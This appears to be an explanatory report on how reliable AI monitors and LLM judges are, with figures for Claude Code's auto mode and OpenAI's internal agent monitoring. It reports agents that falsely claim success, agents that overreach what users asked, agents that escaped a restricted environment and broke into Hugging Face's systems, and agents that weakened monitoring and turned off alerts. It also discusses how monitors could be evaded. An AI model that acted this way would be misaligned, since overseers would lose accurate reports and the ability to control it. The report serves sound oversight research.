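### Verdicts that are repeatable but wrong

Model judges can be highly repeatable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review large sets of files and checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's final report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

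The researchers had Opus judge each of the 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 runs (91.1 percent). In 43 of the other 69, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had failed to mention the gap or had made a false claim, both of which the researchers count as misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading hardly depended on which verdicts the researchers used. It was 80.4 percent by the original verdicts and averaged 81.1 percent when they drew one of the eight at random for each run.

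Opus's task was fairly easy because the researchers gave it a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. The repeated judging also tested only whether Opus's verdicts were consistent, not whether they were correct.

A judge model can be both consistent and biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments. In many of these, a judge compared two answers and then compared them again in the opposite order. An unbiased judge would prefer the first answer half the time overall. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62 percent. Both still scored above 0.95 for repeatability, a measure on which a judge that always chose the first answer would score a perfect 1.

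Norman and colleagues ran every test at temperature zero, which favours repeatability. They cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. They also found that a judge's rank depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a test of conversational answers and twentieth on one that included mathematics and coding, so a general ranking is a poor guide to which model will monitor well.

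A model that judges agents' transcripts can be very consistent and still inaccurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer service agents 2,160 times on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2 percent of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

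The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the runs. They found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have, for example by cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. They judged 55 runs correct in every respect. Im tested several judges on these runs, with and without the policy document, and compared them with a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

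| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy document seems to have made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones. In 53 runs, the annotators judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Sol marked 34 of these as failures without the policy and 51 with it. Its d′ (a measure of how well it separates correct runs from incorrect ones) was about 1.2 in both cases, based on these verdicts and those on the 55 correct runs.

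The rule did well partly because it had information the judges lacked. Someone had to specify in advance whether each task called for a change. The rule also ignores what the change was. It caught only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, and in 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. The sample of forbidden changes is small, and the two annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organisation.

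A monitor can also agree with people most of the time without catching any violations. The annotators judged that most runs complied with the company's policy, so a monitor that called every run compliant would have agreed with them 68.8 percent of the time (after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 runs). None of the four evaluators in the main comparison did better. Overseers therefore need separate miss and false alarm rates.

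Two judges with similar overall accuracy can err in opposite directions. The Judge Reliability Harness, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, edits transcripts so that the right verdict is known. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*) applied it to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, editing 16 transcripts to break the grading rules and 16 to satisfy them. Both models tested made six errors, but Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 violations and wrongly flagged 1 transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Differences of three transcripts in 16 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish which model is stricter in general. Still, the two judges would cause different problems for overseers.

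### Agents that say they have finished

Judges miss some failures because the agent claims to have succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this kind of failure "false success". In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no record of either. Advani found 616 such cases among 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families.

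Advani tested five judges with several kinds of instructions. The best had a 0.64 probability of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never saw, did not help. A much simpler text classifier, trained on word and word-pair frequencies in labelled runs, reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

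The judges relied too heavily on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with wording such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's result only from 0.58 to 0.64.

Confident wording only partly explains the judges' errors. On AppWorld, the agents' records contained only app calls, with no closing message. The judges tended to treat long sequences of calls as a sign of success. The best judge scored only 0.54 at telling false successes from failures the agent had admitted, while a classifier trained on the sequences scored 0.95.

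Advani also reports that people reviewing the most suspicious 10 percent of runs would find 72 percent of false successes with the classifier and 13 percent with the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the difference because nearly half of the runs in the judges' test were false successes, so reviewing a tenth of the runs could find only about a fifth of them, even with a perfect judge. The precision figures imply that only about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes. The ranking probabilities, which don't depend on this proportion, still show a large advantage for the classifier.

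Half of the runs the classifier flagged in the 10 percent review were false alarms. When it was trained on airline runs and ranked retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. The judges were also fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's better results in Im's experiment suggest that newer judges are better, but they don't show that a large model is always the best monitor for a narrow, well-understood failure.

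### Wording, layout and length

A monitor's verdict should not change because an agent put an extra blank line in its report. Dev and colleagues tested this in judge models by changing only the spacing of answers, and separately by paraphrasing them or making them longer or shorter. On most of their benchmarks, layout changes reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrasing did. Judges were also much less stable when they graded essays from 1 to 6 than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content. Each benchmark had only ten samples, so the results identify possible weaknesses but don't measure them precisely.

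Transcript length can have a much larger effect. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. The average result declined smoothly as the transcripts grew longer, but no individual monitor followed this pattern. Some stayed reliable, while two that were almost perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short transcripts didn't predict this difference, so overseers have to test a monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read in use.

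The software around a monitor can also remove evidence before the model reads it. Im tested an automatic check that could block an agent's changes to the database. To save space, the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one run, the agent correctly tried to modify a customer's order, but the order's status appeared at character 950. The checking model rejected the change five times, repeatedly citing the unconfirmed status, and the software eventually blocked it. A better model would not have fixed this error or the one in another run, where the software left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

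### Confidence that overseers can use

People can't check every verdict, so it helps if a monitor can identify those most likely to be wrong. One sign that a verdict may be wrong is that the judge contradicts itself. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges compare pairs of summaries for 30 documents and looked for cycles in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

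On average, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of possible triples formed a cycle when the judges compared the summaries' coherence. Across all the qualities tested, 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle. That share is high partly because each document had eight summaries, which make 56 triples. Even a 0.8 percent rate would affect about 36 percent of documents if the cycles were scattered at random. But cycles were much more common for some documents than for others. For one document, 30 percent of a judge's triples formed cycles, so a low average can hide a few cases that the judge can't handle.

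Gupta and Kumar also tried conformal prediction, a method that turns a single score into a range with a known chance of including the right answer. They first compared a judge's scores, from 1 to 5, with people's scores on a set of calibration examples. If, for example, the two differ by no more than 1 point in 90 percent of cases, then when the judge later gives a summary a 4, the range is 3 to 5, which should include the human score about 90 percent of the time.

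The ranges met this target in all the tests, but many were too wide to be useful. On average, they covered about three of the five possible scores for relevance and almost all five for fluency, so an overseer could learn very little from the fluency ranges.

Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.58 across all the results. But the correlation was lower within each quality, at 0.34 for factual consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance. The method adds the same margin to every score from a given judge on a given quality, so those ranges differ in width mainly because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 gives a range of five scores, while a score of 5 gives a range of three. The method is therefore better at showing which kinds of question a judge answers badly than which individual verdicts to distrust.

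Overseers could use the same method to decide which of a monitor's suspicion scores need a second look. They would need calibration examples that resemble the cases the monitor will be used on, because the guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of harm. The experiment covered only summaries, which are much simpler to judge than agents' transcripts.

### How much a second monitor adds

Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 percent of harmful transcripts. If their errors are independent, both miss the same transcript 4 percent of the time, so together they catch 96 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, together they catch only about 90 percent.

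A correlation of 0.39 is what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

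effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6, because correlation limits the benefit of adding judges just as it does when overseers average correlated observations of an agent.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it appears. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, and judges might share fewer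 errors when they look for clear violations in a transcript.

Other work has found the same problem in different tasks. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product descriptions, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new model family adds more than a new prompt but much less than an independent opinion would. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

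Overseers may gain more by combining different kinds of monitor. Advani found that the text classifier and the best judge each caught some false successes that the other missed, but combining them raised the ranking probability only from 0.834 to 0.855. Combining a judge with a rule that checks the database is more promising, because confident wording can't affect the rule.

### Whether agents should be able to predict the monitor

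Overseers want to know how a monitor will behave, but the agents it watches shouldn't necessarily know. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources decides when to check someone who may be breaking a rule.

Random tax audits show why inspections should be unpredictable to the people they might affect. Suppose a taxpayer can save 1,000 dollars by cheating but will lose 4,000 if an audit reveals it. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected gain (0.8 × 1,000) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4,000). If the tax office audits slightly more than a fifth of returns at random, cheating therefore loses money on average, but if it announces in advance which returns it will audit, everyone else can cheat safely.

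The quality of the inspection should be predictable. If audits detect cheating only 80 percent of the time, the tax office has to audit more than 25 percent of returns to keep the chance of detection above 20 percent, and it can work this out only if it knows the 80 percent figure. If the cheating that audits miss is always of the same kind, such as undeclared cash income, even auditing every return would not deter it. This is another reason to prefer a monitor without a fixed blind spot.

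If a monitor reads every transcript an AI agent produces, overseers don't need to hide which runs they check. They do need to hide this for checks that take more compute or labor, such as a full replay or a human review, which they can apply only to a sample of runs. They can choose the sample with a random number generator and keep its seed secret. The agent then can't predict which runs they will check, even if the verdicts themselves aren't random. An auditor who has the seed can later repeat the selection to confirm that it was fair.

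The comparison with taxpayers holds only if an agent takes the risk of detection into account. The prospect of an audit won't deter an agent from deleting a file by mistake. Random checks are still useful, because they give overseers an unbiased estimate of how often such mistakes happen.

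## Error rates of monitors in everyday use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on monitors that watch coding agents during ordinary work. Anthropic's monitor checks an action before it happens and can block it. OpenAI's monitor, as the company described it in March 2026, reviewed a session after it ended and passed suspicious cases to people.

### Claude Code's two checks

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve every command and file change. They approved 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped reading them. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf.

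Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets some routine actions go ahead without review and uses a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Advani's judges had this weakness, giving higher ratings to agents that sounded confident.

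The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that answers in one word, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action goes ahead. If it is "block", the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

| Test cases | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
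| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only actions that the filter stopped, so it can release actions but can't stop any new ones. It can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Judging by the first two rows, it released about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the filter had stopped and about 11 percent of the harmful ones.

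Anthropic could also have reduced false alarms by making the filter less strict, but this would probably have missed far more harmful actions than adding the slower check did. If suspicion scores are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent this way would have raised the miss rate to about 41 percent, compared with 17 percent with the slower check. Under the same assumption, d′, which measures how well a monitor separates harmful actions from harmless ones, is about 2.9 for the filter alone and about 3.6 with the slower check, so the reasoning does help. This comparison is rough because the two error rates come from different sets of actions.

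Missing more harmful actions in exchange for fewer false alarms makes sense when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are harmful. The filter alone would catch 934 of them and raise about 85,000 false alarms, while the two checks together would catch 830 and raise about 4,000. False alarms also limit how long an agent can work alone. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, but auto mode stops it and calls the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions at the filter's false alarm rate of 8.5 percent, and after about 5,000 actions at the two checks' combined rate of 0.4 percent.

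The 17 percent figure is much less certain than the 0.4 percent figure because it is based on only 52 cases, about 9 of which the classifier missed. The true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreaching actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to spot too.

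In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Engineers tried rewording its instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses look more like a repeated mistake than random variation. If so, running the classifier several times on the same action would help very little.

### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

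Consent is hardest to judge when an instruction is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests about running and maintaining software systems. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the request left open which things the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. For instance, a user might ask the agent to remove old backups without saying how old.

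The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the harmful ones, with an uncertainty range of 74 to 87 percent.

Part of the gap between 17 and 81 percent comes from what the researchers counted. Of the 253 actions, 36.8 percent were of kinds that auto mode allows without review, so the classifier could not catch them. But it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful actions among the 160 it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Anthropic measured misses on actions from its employees' work, whereas every request in this test was deliberately ambiguous.

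The classifier's false alarm rate on the 160 actions was 31.9 percent. It blocked about 30 percent of the harmful actions and 32 percent of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. By this benchmark's definition of harm, blocking three actions in ten at random would have worked about as well.

The miss rate another company should expect depends on how clearly its staff write their instructions, so neither set of figures predicts it. If a fifth of the harmful actions the classifier reads followed requests as vague as these, and it missed 17 percent of the others, its overall miss rate would be about 28 percent.

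Anthropic has changed the classifier since this test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve auto mode. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On attacks that Apollo kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. An overseer who updates a monitor therefore has to repeat old tests and run new ones. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

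### The classifier against human reviewers

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August, it published an experiment on how carefully people check actions.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, telling them they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment, approving or rejecting the agent's requests. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

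| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

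The testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same throughout. This is direct evidence for the value of a steady monitor, because its catch rate in short sessions also applies to long ones. Fatigue explains little of the overall gap between the testers and the classifier, though, because the classifier would still have caught five times as many commands if the testers had stayed at 17 percent.

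The experiment may make people look more careless than they are, because the testers had none of their own work at stake. Someone whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read a request properly. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It reported no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4 percent measured in March makes this unlikely, but it came from an earlier version. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89 percent is weak evidence about the ambiguous cases that Ji and colleagues studied.

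Records of real use support the idea that people approve by habit. Users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. This may be only because they disagree with plans more often, but the contrast still suggests that human review works better for a few substantial decisions than for hundreds of small ones.

Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how common such harm was overall.

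An outside test of planted instructions provides even less evidence about the monitor. None of 720 attempts redirected Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09 percent, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

Companies that use auto mode mostly know how often it blocks actions, not how often those blocks are correct. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to check a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

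One Gusto engineer goes back to approving each action himself when he works on live systems, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. The testers' results suggest he should keep those sessions short.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported figures the company released in March. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, classified any problem by category and severity, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic was outside its coverage.

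Unlike the auto mode classifier, this monitor read the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. An action monitor can stop a harmful act even if the reasoning gives no sign of it, and a reasoning monitor may detect a bad intention behind an act that looks harmless.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of trajectories and raised no alerts at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming (sustained deception in pursuit of a hidden goal). About 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

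Even with only 10 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be 1 in 10,000, so the false alarm rate at this level was at most about 0.01 percent. That is low enough for people to investigate every case. But this rate does not measure how often the monitor missed something, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms.

The absence of severe alerts has the same limitation. If the monitor caught every severe case, finding none in 20 million trajectories would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 20 million were severe. If it caught only a tenth of them, the upper limit would be about 3 in 2 million. If it could not recognise them at all, there would be no upper limit. Tarre reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI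 said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

### Two public objections

Readers of the announcement objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to watch itself. If that model began to work against the company, it might not report its own copies. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that this was a concern the company needed to measure. He thought the most capable models were still the best choice for now, partly because the main problem so far was agents too intent on finishing a task. He added that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory.

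Older models help if they make different mistakes, but *SynthAVE* found that models from the same family share more errors, so a model from another company would probably help more. Replacing the strongest model with a weaker trusted monitor can also mean missing more cases. In October, OpenAI said that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol had caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because engineers had tuned the instructions for Sol.

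OpenAI's evidence that the monitor worked was that it had flagged every incident employees reported separately, as well as some they hadn't reported. The critic also objected that matching staff reports was a weak test, and asked how the monitor performed against behaviour designed to escape it.

Comparing two sources in this way can work well. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. Similarly, the share of employees' reports that the monitor also flagged would estimate its catch rate, if employees and the monitor found cases independently. But employees mostly notice conspicuous incidents, which are also the easiest for a monitor to find, so this share would tend to overstate the catch rate. And if employees had reported only a handful of incidents, it would be weak evidence even if the monitor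 had flagged them all.

The researcher answered that an agent would first have to think of a way to escape the monitor, and that current models' reasoning was open enough for the monitor to detect such planning. He also said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. His argument about open reasoning has since become weaker, because OpenAI now says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

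### Changes after July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes failures in a long-running model that the company's tests before internal release had missed. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring access to a limited group. Gaps in monitoring coverage were a larger problem. The March figures applied to everyday coding work. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the expanded system that the company described in October.

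About 10 percent of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may also have gone unreviewed between May and July, although monitoring was supposed to be in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted ones, found this when they tested the monitoring system over three weeks in July and August. A monitor that reviews 90 percent of harmful runs and catches 90 percent of those it reviews would catch 81 percent overall. The review was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the testers found, but they did not assess the later changes.

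In October, OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring system and turned off alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

The expanded system covers every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it covered all internal deployments that use tools. Like auto mode, it begins with a filter that uses little compute and allows many false alarms to miss less. A model then reviews the flagged cases, and an investigating agent reconstructs the most suspicious ones. For sensitive work, another automatic check compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

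The system also sends the next stage a random 5 percent of the activity that the filter did not flag, so OpenAI can estimate how much harmful activity the filter misses. If the filter passes a million trajectories and later stages find 4 harmful ones in the 50,000 sampled, the filter has probably missed about 80 in total. The estimate leaves out anything harmful that the later stages miss too. It also doesn't apply to internal Codex traffic or the training of the most advanced models, which, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, skip the filter and go straight to the reviewing model.

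OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. No outside group has published a check of this result, and OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when the monitors detected a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Neither case shows how often the monitors miss incidents, and OpenAI's October description contained no detection rates.

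False alarms still determine how quickly people respond. Diario TI reports that they prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts switched on around the clock for all its work. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at night. Most others reach staff during working hours, and urgent alerts are off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Unanswered false alarms would then stop legitimate work, so the company would need an even lower false alarm rate to use the safeguard widely.

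## Inconsistent answers as evidence of error

Variation between runs makes an agent harder to monitor, but it can also help overseers find mistakes. If they ask a model the same question ten times and the answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong. This method, called resampling, requires neither the correct answer nor access to the model's internals. It works as long as the model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right.

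### Checking a passage against other versions

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses resampling to look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about him gives "footballer" a very high probability, so nearly every sample will contain it. The samples differ after "John Smith is a" because many occupations are about equally likely.

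The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then write each one 20 more times at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate of five versions of the test, ChatGPT checked whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's suspicion score is the share of new passages that don't support it. If 14 of the 20 fail to support a claimed birthplace, the sentence scores 0.7.

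Annotators labelled 1,908 sentences and found inaccuracies in 73 percent. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 out of 100 for average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over different thresholds. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 88, and flagging sentences at random would have scored 73 because so many were inaccurate. In a harder test that counted only serious errors in passages that weren't entirely made up, SelfCheckGPT scored 53 and random flagging scored 30.

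### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, so a method that compares only the words will see disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem in three steps:

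1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread across them.

In the simpler of two versions, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

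Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning. Their entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. The other version of this measure also uses the probability of each answer's tokens, but it performs about equally well.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a 0.79 probability of ranking a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. The probability was 0.69 for entropy based on wording alone and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

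The grouping step can cause false warnings. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". A year doesn't imply a specific date, so the method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a possible error.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method doesn't cover lies or mistakes a model has learned from its training data. Resampling therefore detects few errors in a model with low error-incoherence, because most of that model's errors are repeated mistakes.

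### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well different methods detect them. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. This test is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time has only a 46 percent chance of repeating it in all 15 samples. But the fairly low temperature makes repetition more likely.

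The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each. Resampling could catch up to three-quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger one's. Overseers would still miss no more errors with the larger model, because it makes 200 fewer errors in total, all of them inconsistent ones.

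Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models and two sets of questions. One uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, another asks the model whether its answer is true, and a third uses semantic entropy. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values. For each detector, the table shows the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, averaged over the eight published results.

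| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, familiar question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, new question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, familiar question set | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probes on two models, new question set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors because correct answers sometimes vary, while these errors hardly ever do. The definition of self-consistent errors almost guarantees this result. The probes' lower scores are more informative because the definition doesn't involve internal values. They suggest that a model's internal state when it repeats an error looks more like its state when it is right.

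For the last two rows, the researchers gave the question and the first model's answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's internal values, and combined the two probes' scores. They had noticed that different models rarely repeat the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. In the other cases, the larger model may have been right, made a different mistake, or varied between answers. Another model isn't automatically an independent check, though, since Kohli's nine judges shared many of their errors.

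The added model was larger than the original in all these comparisons, so the improvement may have come mainly from its greater knowledge. A separate test with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Qwen's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a smaller Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The method takes much less computing than resampling because the added model processes the answer only once. But it requires access to both models' internal values, which customers of closed models don't have.

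### Repeated errors in other models

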